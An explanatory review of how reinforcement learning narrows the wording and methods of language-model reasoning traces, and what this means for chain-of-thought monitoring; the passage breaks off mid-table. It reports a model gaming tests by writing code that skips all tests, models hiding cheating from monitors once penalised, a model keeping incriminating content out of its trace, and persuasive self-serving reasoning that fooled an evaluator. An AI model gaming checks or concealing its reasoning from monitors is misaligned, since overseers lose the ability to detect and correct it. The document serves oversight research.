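# Uniform phrasing in reasoning traces trained by reinforcement learning, and its effect on monitoring

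## What is a reasoning trace, how does reinforcement learning shape it, and why is it monitored?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is the text that a language model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained their strongest models to write long traces, largely by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. Traces from such models tend to repeat the same few phrases ("Wait", "Let me double-check") and the same order of steps, which is called stylistic homogenization. The wording matters because people and other AI models read traces to catch misbehaviour, and it is not obvious whether uniform wording helps or misleads them.

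### Tokens, traces and working memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris", while after "Let me" it may be spread over "check", "try", "think" and many others. A program randomly picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Policy entropy measures how uncertain these choices are on average.

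A model generates its reasoning trace by the same process as its answer. The only difference is that the trace comes first, usually between markers that separate it from the answer. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so whatever the model writes in the trace can affect what it writes later. For example, a model computing 17 × 24 can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two to get 408.

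*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that transformers, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, have to use the reasoning trace as a form of working memory when a task takes enough dependent steps. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can return from a late layer to an early one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom. A chain of dependent steps longer than the stack therefore has to pass through the text at some point. Korbak and colleagues add that people can, by default, understand the trace, since models learn from human writing before reinforcement learning begins. This second claim is an observation about current models, because the architecture does not prevent a model from using ordinary words with private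 meanings.

### Imitation and reward

There are two common ways to teach a model to write traces, and they treat wording very differently.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the wording of given texts, token by token. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek assembled 776,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. At each position, training raises the probability of the token in the solution. If the solution has "hence" where the model would have written "therefore", training makes "hence" more likely, even though the mathematics is the same.

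In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the model writes its own trace and answer, so training needs no worked solutions. An automatic check tests whether the answer is right, for instance by comparing a number with the known result or by running a program against test cases. Because the check covers only the answer, a trace gets the same reward whether it says "hence" or "therefore", as long as the answer is the same.

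DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no SFT beforehand, because the developers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. They rewarded correct answers and correctly placed tags around the reasoning, but did not reward the reasoning itself. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew much longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, an early case of language drift. For the released model, R1, the developers added a round of SFT on a few thousand conversational traces before the reinforcement learning. Both methods can therefore influence the phrasing of a finished model's traces.

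### One training step

R1 and R1-Zero learned through an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. A step begins with a question. The model writes a group of traces and answers to it, 16 in the case of R1-Zero, and the checker scores each one. In the plainest version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, a correct answer scores 1 and any other answer 0. The algorithm then turns each score *r* into an "advantage" *A* by comparing it with the rest of the group:

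*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct trace has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Other splits give other values:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
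| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

When the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that question. A single right answer among wrong ones is reinforced most strongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the extra weight on groups with mostly right or mostly wrong answers as a bias of the method. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation, though the model then learns less from those rare successes.

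In the update step, GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. Training raises the probability of each token, given the text before it, if the advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. An R1-Zero trace could run to 32,768 tokens (later 65,536), and a single number set the direction of the update for all of them, including the decisive algebra, the false starts, and words like "hmm" and "so".

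RLVR shapes phrasing mainly because the reward depends only on the answer, while the update acts on all the wording. If "let me double-check" occurs in 3 of the 4 correct traces in the earlier group and in 3 of the 12 wrong ones, it gets a net push of about +3.5 (3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58), leaving aside differences in length. If it had occurred in a quarter of the correct traces and a quarter of the wrong ones, the pushes would have cancelled. So a phrase gains when it is more common in correct traces than in wrong ones, whether or not it helped produce the right answers. DeepSeek-AI saw a sudden rise in the word "wait" partway through R1-Zero's training, though no rule rewarded it.

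GRPO limits how far each training step can move the model in two ways. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and clips the ratio, so that there is little to gain from a very large change. It also penalises distance from a reference copy of the model. For R1-Zero the weight on that penalty was small (0.001, against 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*), and the developers replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference also changed over the 10,400 steps of training. Each step used 512 traces, about 5.3 million in all, and the reward did not depend on their choice of words.

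### Why developers read traces

A CoT monitor is an automated system that reads a model's trace, often together with its actions and its answer, and flags anything suspicious. The monitor is usually a second language model with instructions on what to look for. A developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to monitor a reasoning model being trained on programming tasks. The reasoning model received a partly finished code repository and instructions to make all the tests pass. In one trace, it wrote that it could define a function that always skips the tests, wrote out the function, and added, "This should skip all tests." It then put the function in the repository, and GPT-4o flagged the case. A monitor that could read traces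 as well as actions caught far more cheating than one that saw only actions, probably because one planted flaw is hard to find in thousands of lines of code.

Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, argue that a trace may contain things that training has removed from the output, such as a plan to cheat. Developers reward final outputs for looking helpful and harmless, but training that rewards only outcomes puts no such pressure on the trace. Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on necessity and propensity. Necessity means that a model can't do hard enough tasks without using the trace as working memory. The most serious harms, such as a long and covert act of sabotage, probably require this kind of reasoning. Propensity means that a model often writes its reasoning down even on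 easier tasks, where it doesn't have to. Propensity is the weaker support, because a model that can do without the trace can also leave things out of it. For these easier tasks, Korbak and colleagues warn against taking a clean trace as strong evidence of safety.

They also think the opportunity is fragile and could be lost in several ways. More reinforcement learning on outcomes could make traces less readable, since the reward doesn't require readable English. Developers could reward or punish the content of traces directly. OpenAI tried this by penalising its model whenever the monitor flagged a trace. The model cheated somewhat less, but the monitor missed almost all the remaining cheating. Training on the final answer can also change the trace, because the same weights produce both texts. New architectures might also do long reasoning internally, without needing to write it down.

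*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) identifies the underlying difficulty with monitoring reasoning traces. Training shapes the trace to help produce a rewarded output, but a monitor uses it to predict whether something is wrong with that output. The trace is useful for monitoring only to the extent that training happened to preserve the information the monitor needs.

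Some of the feared loss of monitorability has since occurred. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was better at controlling its own trace and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and most of its evidence of evasion came from tests that instructed the model to evade. The cause is unsettled. Press reports say Astra has a "looped" design, which runs the same layers several times before each token, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested small open looped models by telling them to hide a hint they had used. Doubling the number of loops cut one model's monitorability score on logic questions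 from 77.9% to 41.8%, but scores on most other kinds of task barely changed, and looped models as a group did no worse than ordinary models of similar size.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Discussions of monitoring often run together three properties that need separate evidence.

*Legibility* is how well an outside reader can follow a trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model grade it from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Five reasoning models of 2025 scored above 97% of the maximum on hard problems they had solved. The grade measures only readability, so a trace can get full marks even if its reasoning is confused or it contains no information about the answer. A boilerplate trace that fitted any problem equally well would be perfectly legible.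 Emmons and colleagues therefore also grade *coverage*, which is whether the trace contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer.

*Faithfulness* is how far a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers cannot yet fully read that computation from a model's internals, so they test faithfulness indirectly, for example by planting a clue in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can identify properties of the model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what it is shown. It depends on the monitor as well as the text, so the same trace can be more monitorable with a better monitor.

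A reasoning trace can be legible and unfaithful yet still useful to a monitor. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which models received mathematics problems too hard for them, along with a clue that leaked the answer. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue. To illustrate how they judged the traces, the researchers made up one for the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model fails to solve the problem, reports a dream in which it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, wonders what 16 plus 7 might be, and answers 23. The text is legible, but it is unfaithful by a strict standard, since there was no dream. Any alert monitor would still see that 23 did not come from solving the problem. In the real data, METR's detector, which never saw the clues, caught 99.3% of the cases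 of clue use and correctly cleared 96.2% of the honest solutions. The models were not trying very hard to hide anything, so these figures are little evidence of how well a monitor would do on carefully deceptive traces.

Conversely, a monitor can misjudge a trace even when it is readable and appears connected to the model's answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jurors had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. They unanimously accepted one trace's argument that stray null characters would make a program set aside too little memory for a piece of text. The argument is wrong, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character, and two human reviewers rejected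 it. Across the full test of one model's analyses, the jury matched the human grades 42% of the time. Always guessing the most common grade would have matched them 53% of the time. The traces were readable, and interventions on the model's internals gave modest evidence that they were connected to its verdicts, but the jury could not reliably tell sound arguments from ones that only sounded like security analysis.

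Even a faithful trace can mislead the monitor. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models that learned through reinforcement learning to reason towards a convenient conclusion. One model was told to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but it took the immediate gain and justified the choice so persuasively that the evaluator marked it as compliant. Such a trace may accurately record reasoning that is itself misleading.

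Uniform phrasing could affect each of these properties differently, and a high legibility score would not show how. It might help a monitor by making unusual passages stand out, or it might stay the same while the reasoning changes, so that the monitor misses the change.

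## How uniform do traces become, and in what respects?

A model's reasoning traces can be uniform in several ways. The model might solve one problem in nearly the same words every time, use the same words for every problem, or vary its words while always trying the same method. Researchers have looked for all three, mostly in small open models solving math problems and puzzles. Reinforcement learning tends to increase all three kinds, but by different amounts. The most common measures are much more sensitive to wording than to method.

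### Diversity over a training run

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, tracked the wording of traces throughout training. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, once with GRPO and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster to encourage exploration. Each run lasted 200 steps, about six passes through the problems, with no penalty for diverging from the original model. At successive checkpoints, they sampled 32 traces for each of 300 training problems and compared the traces for each problem on three measures.

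*Lexical diversity* is the number of different strings of one to five words in the traces, divided by the number expected for text of that length. For example, "let me check let me think" contains five two-word strings but only four different ones, because "let me" occurs twice. The division corrects for length, since long texts contain more repetition than short ones.

*Logical diversity* relies on a second model that compares pairs of traces. A pair counts as similar if one trace implies the other, and as different if they contradict each other.

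*Semantic diversity* is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of pairs of traces. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

All three measures fell steadily in both runs, even though DAPO encourages exploration. Part of the fall in logical diversity may reflect better answers, since traces that reach the same correct result contradict each other less often. Lexical diversity also fell when the researchers pooled the traces for all 300 problems, so the model was drawing on a smaller stock of strings overall as well as repeating itself on each problem.

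To find out which strings were recurring, Zhang and colleagues took 50 problems and collected every three-word string that appeared in at least half of the traces for a problem. GPT-4o sorted these into restatements of the problem, boilerplate such as "To solve this problem", mathematical steps such as "x = y + 2", and a remainder. Boilerplate and restatements grew slowly. The mathematical strings multiplied, both on problems from the training set and on new ones:

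| Training step | Recurring mathematical strings, training problems | Recurring mathematical strings, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 856 | 840 |
| 100 | 2,240 | 1,684 |
| 150 | 3,817 | 2,639 |
| 200 | 4,673 | 3,476 |

Noticeable phrases such as "Let me double-check" thus account for little of the new repetition. Repetition rose about 70% as much on new problems as on training problems, so most of the rise looks like a general habit rather than a memory of particular problems. The counts are raw totals, so they can rise if traces get longer and have more room for recurring strings. A model that gets more answers right will also write the same correct equation more often, which is harmless.

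The researchers also grouped the recurring mathematical strings by the traces they occurred in, so each cluster roughly corresponds to one way of setting out a solution. Most training problems had a handful of clusters, so the model had settled on a few set solutions rather than one. It had at most two clusters on 44.9% of training problems, compared with 22.45% of new ones. The gap was smaller for at most four clusters, at 67.35% compared with 55.10%. These percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 49 (22 and 11 for at most two clusters), so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its exact size.

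### Recognising a training problem by its traces

The gap in uniformity between training problems and new ones is large enough to show whether a model was trained on a given problem. Zhang and colleagues devised the Min-kNN distance to detect this from the model's outputs alone. Companies often don't disclose which problems they trained a model on, and a benchmark loses its value if its problems were among them.

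The method samples 32 traces for a problem and computes the edit distance between every pair, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a number between 0 and 1. For each trace, the method keeps only the distance to its nearest neighbour. It then averages the *k* smallest of these, with *k* = 10:

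Min-kNN(*x*) = (1/*k*) × (sum of the *k* smallest nearest-neighbour distances for problem *x*)

Suppose a problem had only four traces, with nearest-neighbour distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and *k* were 2. The score would be 0.1, although the plain average is 0.325. A problem therefore gets a low score if some of its traces are nearly identical to another, even if the rest differ. This makes the score suitable for a model that reuses a few set solutions.

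Such a detector is usually measured by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training problem as more likely to have been in the training data than a random new one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Across eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, Min-kNN averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.57 to 0.80. The best of six older methods, which measures how predictable the text is to the model, averaged 0.60. Rewording the training problems barely changed the AUC (0.71 against 0.72 on one model), so the uniformity depends on the problem rather than its exact wording. Detection worked better for mathematics (0.80) than for code (0.69) on a model trained on both.

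An AUC of 0.70 shows a real but moderate difference. Problem difficulty may explain part of it for the four public models, because their new problems came mainly from hard competitions, and hard problems may produce more varied traces whether or not a model has seen them. The other four models provide a check, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same type of logic puzzle. These models averaged 0.68, against 0.72 for the public models, so difficulty probably explains only a small part of the result.

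### Uniform within a prompt or across prompts

Most of these measurements compare traces for the same prompt. A person reading traces may care more about whether they differ from one prompt to another, and information theory offers a way to separate the two. Let *X* be the prompt and *Z* the trace. The total diversity of traces is their entropy in bits,

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

where *p*(*z*) is the share of traces that are exactly *z*. (Policy entropy applies the same idea to single tokens.) This total splits into two parts:

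*H*(*Z*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)

The conditional entropy *H*(*Z*|*X*) measures how diverse the traces are for a fixed prompt. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) measures how much information a trace contains about its prompt.

Suppose a model receives four prompts equally often and has a different fixed trace for each. Then *H*(*Z*) = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. The prompt determines the trace, so *H*(*Z*|*X*) = 0 and *I*(*X*;*Z*) = 2 bits, which is enough to identify the prompt from the trace.

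Now suppose the model picks at random from the same four traces whatever the prompt. *H*(*Z*) is again 2 bits, but knowing the prompt doesn't narrow the choice, so *H*(*Z*|*X*) is also 2 bits and *I*(*X*;*Z*) is 0. The traces are as diverse overall as before, but they carry no information about the prompt.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use this split to distinguish four states of a model's reasoning, and small variations on the example illustrate all of them:

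| Traces for four equally likely prompts | Total (bits) | Between prompts, *I*(*X*;*Z*) | Within a prompt | Name in *RAGEN-2* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each prompt has its own four traces | 4 | 2 | 2 | Diverse reasoning |
| Each prompt has its own single trace | 2 | 2 | 0 | Compressed reasoning |
| All prompts share the same four traces | 2 | 0 | 2 | Template collapse |
| All prompts share a single trace | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |

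Zhang and colleagues' per-problem measures roughly approximate *H*(*Z*|*X*), and their pooled lexical measure roughly approximates *H*(*Z*). Both kinds of measure fell, but mutual information is *H*(*Z*) minus *H*(*Z*|*X*), so these results don't show whether the traces became more or less informative about the problem. The strings that multiplied fastest were specific to each problem, so the model was probably moving towards compressed reasoning rather than a template.

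High mutual information between tasks and traces is not enough for a monitor to detect cheating. If a model cheats on half of its attempts at a task but writes the same task-specific trace every time, a monitor can tell from the trace which task the model was attempting, but not whether it cheated.

### Template collapse

Wang and colleagues observed template collapse in models trained as agents, which act over several turns and receive feedback. They mainly used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and the tasks included the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, crossing a slippery grid, mathematics, web search, online shopping and programming.

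The researchers estimated mutual information with a matching test because it can't be computed exactly for long texts. The test takes a batch of prompts and one trace that the model wrote for one of them, computes the probability the model assigns to that trace after each prompt, and picks the prompt that makes it most probable. The pick is usually right if traces depend on their prompts, but right only by chance if they are templates, which is 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts. A second version of the test compares the trace's average log-probability per token under its true prompt with its log-probability under an equal mixture of all the prompts. The difference is close to zero for a template.

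During training without a countermeasure, the estimate fell before the agents' success rate did, while the entropy within each prompt stayed high, so a developer who tracked only entropy would have missed the decline. Across runs with different settings, one version of the estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. The first correlation is modest, but it shows that the two parts of the total behave differently. Checking the format of the output did not help either, since some runs produced almost perfectly formatted traces that depended little on the prompt.

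The collapse varied in degree. In one comparison on Sokoban, the matching test succeeded 54% of the time at the point where an ordinary run performed best and 84% of the time in a run that trained only on the most informative prompts, both far above chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards.

They also saw traces get shorter in eight environments, several of them reproductions of other groups' experiments, and interpreted this as a sign of templates. Shortening is weak evidence by itself, because a model can also shorten its traces by leaving out what it doesn't need. The matching test can err in the opposite direction and miss templated reasoning, because a trace that merely copied its prompt would be very easy to match. A high score therefore shows that the text depends on the prompt, but not that the reasoning does.

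### Wording and method

A model that always writes "x = y + 2" may have only one method or several that share an equation. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual diversity measures can distinguish the two cases. They counted two correct solutions as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), set the problem up differently, or viewed it from a different perspective. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees judged 80 pairs of solutions. Two people judged each pair, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs.

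The usual measures often disagreed with these judgements. In one case, two solutions both used the discriminant of a quadratic but arranged the algebra differently, while a third used another method with similar notation. Measures based on shared word pairs and on embeddings both rated the two discriminant solutions as further apart than a pair that used different methods. One reason is that correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their method, with a median overlap in single words of 61.2%. Another is that small rewrites, such as turning *y* = *mx* + *b* into *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0, were enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different ones.

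Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out in *PLDiv* that counts of shared words can also miss a narrowing of ideas when different words express the same idea.

The recurring strings and edit distances that Zhang and colleagues report are therefore evidence about wording, including mathematical notation. Their embedding measure also responds to content, but it can't isolate method. The same caution applies to *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025), which describes its results as being about reasoning paths but counts traces as the same path if they share enough short strings of characters. The study compared public models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after training, sampling 256 traces for each competition problem.

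Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong traces, partly because the model made fewer mistakes. But it also reduced the number of distinct correct traces, even though correct traces had become more common. SFT on traces from a stronger reasoning model instead added new correct traces and kept many wrong ones.

Matsutani and colleagues then analyzed individual steps by converting every sentence into an embedding and sorting the sentences from all the models into 2,000 groups. They treated each trace as a path from group to group. When the groups are ranked from most to least visited, the number of visits falls roughly exponentially with rank. Reinforcement learning made this decline about 2.5 times steeper, while SFT reduced its rate to about a third. For example, if visits halved every 50 ranks before training, they would halve every 20 ranks after reinforcement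 learning and every 150 after SFT. Reinforcement learning therefore concentrated the reasoning in a small number of frequently used sentence types. The conference version of *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* extends the analysis from mathematics to code. The sentence groups reflect content as well as wording because they are based on embeddings, and the models differed in training data as well as training method.

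### Do models try fewer methods?

To measure method directly, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions by approach, and its decisions matched human labels 85% of the time. They trained two Qwen models with GRPO for 100 steps and counted the approaches in sets of 16 correct solutions to the same problem. The average fell 22% for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 2.302 to 1.786, and 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 1.956 to 1.761. Training narrowed the range of methods, but the models used only about two per problem to begin with. The test also excluded any problem on which a version of the smaller model failed to produce 16 correct solutions, so it provides little evidence about hard problems, where a second method may matter most.

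Wording can even become more varied while methods become less varied. Lee and colleagues examined a training method that adds a reward for varied text. It kept the text varied, but the number of approaches fell to 1.519 and 1.524, lower than with plain GRPO. Over the later part of training, 80.6% of the gain in textual variety came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

Zhou and Li (2026) avoided the need for a judge in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* by using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 work. A program can list every valid solution, treating reorderings as the same, so researchers can measure what share of them a model ever finds. The phrasing around the arithmetic does not affect this share.

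Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of valid solutions found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. These figures come from 320 attempts at each of 150 puzzles. The chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 256 attempts also fell, from 59.6% to 38.5%. A separate GRPO run showed the same pattern, with the share of solutions falling from 46.7% to 26.8%. In the first run, the share had risen from 9.7% before training to its peak at step 50, while the model was learning to give answers in a valid format.

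Most of the narrowing took place at the start of the solution. Zhou and Li compared the probabilities that an early and a late version of the model assigned to a set of valid solutions. Per token, the drop in probability was 16 times larger before the first arithmetic operation than after it in the first run, and 11 times larger in the GRPO run. When they gave the late model from the first run only an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", for solutions it rarely attempted, its rate of reaching a valid solution of that kind rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model could still complete many of these solutions but seldom started them on its own. In larger models on standard mathematics problems, the first calculation also became less varied after reinforcement learning, though on longer problems some of the problem arose later in the solution.

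### Which reasoning moves disappear

Traces can also be compared by what each passage does, a level between wording and overall method. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) cut traces into passages of 80 to 250 tokens and labelled each with one of nine moves, such as planning, computing, checking, hypothesising (making a tentative claim to test) and backtracking. They then looked for motifs, or recurring sequences of moves.

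They first trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by SFT on puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek model, and then by reinforcement learning on puzzles. They tested it on difficult mathematics problems, which neither stage included. The average number of passages of each kind per trace changed as follows:

| Move | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | 4.6 | 8.1 |
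| Checking | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Setting up notation | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Hypothesising | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Backtracking | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The model settled into long chains of calculation and checking. A pattern of five passages alternating between the two became 3.4 times as common. On the training puzzles, hypothesising and backtracking fell by 95 to 98% in 20 steps. The model still got better at mathematics, and the share of hard problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 23% to 29%. A narrower set of moves therefore does not always mean that a model can solve fewer problems, although in the Countdown result the chance of solving a puzzle in many attempts did fall.

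Maniparambil and colleagues think the model gave up the exploratory moves because its first approach to a training puzzle was usually right, which is less often true of hard mathematics. They support this with another version, trained with a bonus for correct traces that the model would have been unlikely to produce before reinforcement learning. This version backtracked about as often as the model did before that training, and it solved 36% of the problems when given 32 attempts at each. On the 16 problems that only this version solved, sequences of hypothesising and backtracking occurred in 3 of the 24 successful traces and 8 of the 488 failed ones. These sequences were much more common in successful traces, but 21 of the 24 lacked them, so they can't directly account for most of the gain.

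These results concern reasoning moves more than phrases, but wording could still affect them, because the software cuts traces partly at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". A change in wording could therefore change where a passage begins and how it is labelled. The direction of change seems to depend on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. "Wait" became more common in R1-Zero, which began without SFT on reasoning traces, whereas the OLMo model had already learned to hypothesise and backtrack from another model's traces and then largely stopped doing both.

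## Why does reinforcement learning favour a few phrasings?

Most of the rewards in these experiments did not depend on wording, yet the models' wording became less varied along with their methods. The most developed explanation starts from the model's uncertainty about its next token. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning makes likely tokens even more likely, and habitual phrases are made up of likely tokens. The theory covers all tokens, so its implications for style have to be inferred.

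### Measuring uncertainty

At position *t* in a trace, the model gives each token *v* in its vocabulary a probability *p*ₜ(*v*). The token-level entropy at that position is

*H*ₜ = −Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) ln *p*ₜ(*v*)

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when two tokens share it equally and 2.30 when ten do.

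Policy entropy is the average of these values over the text a model writes. For a trace of *T* tokens, the average is

(1/*T*) × (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*_T)

and policy entropy is the mean of this quantity over the traces for a batch of prompts. Researchers call a rapid fall towards zero *entropy collapse*.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, saw entropy fall in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and code, with no bonus for entropy and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Training ran for 2,400 updates, and on average 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200. By update 800 both figures were above 90%, so entropy and accuracy changed little in the last two thirds of training.

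### Does a model pay for accuracy with entropy?

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted the relation between accuracy *R* and policy entropy *H* in these runs:

*R* = −*a* exp(*H*) + *b*

The coefficients *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. The predicted ceiling on accuracy is *b* − *a*, reached at zero entropy. With made-up values of *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7, accuracy would be 16% at 1 nat, 37% at 0.5 nats and 48% at 0.1 nats, with a ceiling of 50%. The researchers used only the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm did not change the curve.

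This is good evidence that accuracy and entropy are regularly related, but weaker evidence that accuracy requires a loss of entropy. Two quantities that both change quickly at first and then level off often fit a smooth curve. Cui and colleagues say the relation is not universal, since groups using other starting models or other kinds of training data saw different patterns.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the relation between entropy and accuracy by intervening on entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value of 0.37 nats. The model averaged 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 20.4% before training. A run without the bonus reached 45.0%, and its entropy fell to 0.02 nats. The model could therefore reach about the same accuracy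 without losing most of its entropy, so the curve describes only training without such an intervention.

### The covariance account

To choose a token, a model first computes a score for each one, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit raises its probability at the expense of the others. Cui and colleagues, building on an earlier derivation by Jiacai Liu, worked out how one update changes the entropy of the next-token choice in a context *s*:

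*H*(new) − *H*(old) ≈ −η × Cov( ln π(*a*|*s*), π(*a*|*s*) × *A*(*s*,*a*) )

Here η is the step size and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of token *a* before the update. *A*(*s*,*a*) is the token's advantage, which is how much better than average the model does when it continues with *a*. The covariance weights each token by its probability.

The product π × *A* is the change in a token's logit when η is 1. The covariance is positive when the logits of likely tokens rise and those of unlikely tokens fall, and because of the minus sign, a positive covariance lowers entropy. An unlikely token with a high advantage raises entropy instead.

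The formula also shows how training can widen the gap in probability between two equally useful phrases. Suppose a model writes "Wait" with probability 0.6, "Hold on" with probability 0.2 and "Therefore" with probability 0.2. "Wait" and "Hold on" each have an advantage of +0.25, and "Therefore" has an advantage of −1. With a step size of 1, the expected logit changes are +0.15 for "Wait", +0.05 for "Hold on" and −0.20 for "Therefore". "Wait" was 3 times as likely as "Hold on" and is now 3.3 times as likely. Its lead grows because the model samples it more often, so training reinforces it more often.

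Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, though it need not be, and was largest on easy problems. They think this is because the model's confidence is fairly well calibrated, so the text it is most likely to write tends to lead to correct answers. If so, a habitual phrase would be reinforced because it appears in habitual solutions, which are mostly right on easy problems.

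### One update by hand

For example, suppose that at one point in a trace the model can write only "Wait", with probability 0.6, or "Hold on", with probability 0.4, and that each phrase counts as one token. The model writes four traces. Three use "Wait", and two of those reach the correct answer. The fourth uses "Hold on" and gets the answer wrong. Half the answers are correct, so GRPO gives each correct trace an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

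For each trace, the update moves the logit of the phrase it used by (1 − *p*) × *A*, and the logit of the other phrase by −*p* × *A*, where *p* is the probability of the phrase whose logit is moving:

| Trace | Advantage | Push on "Wait" | Push on "Hold on" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait", correct | +1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| "Wait", correct | +1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| "Wait", wrong | −1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
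| "Hold on", wrong | −1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Average | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

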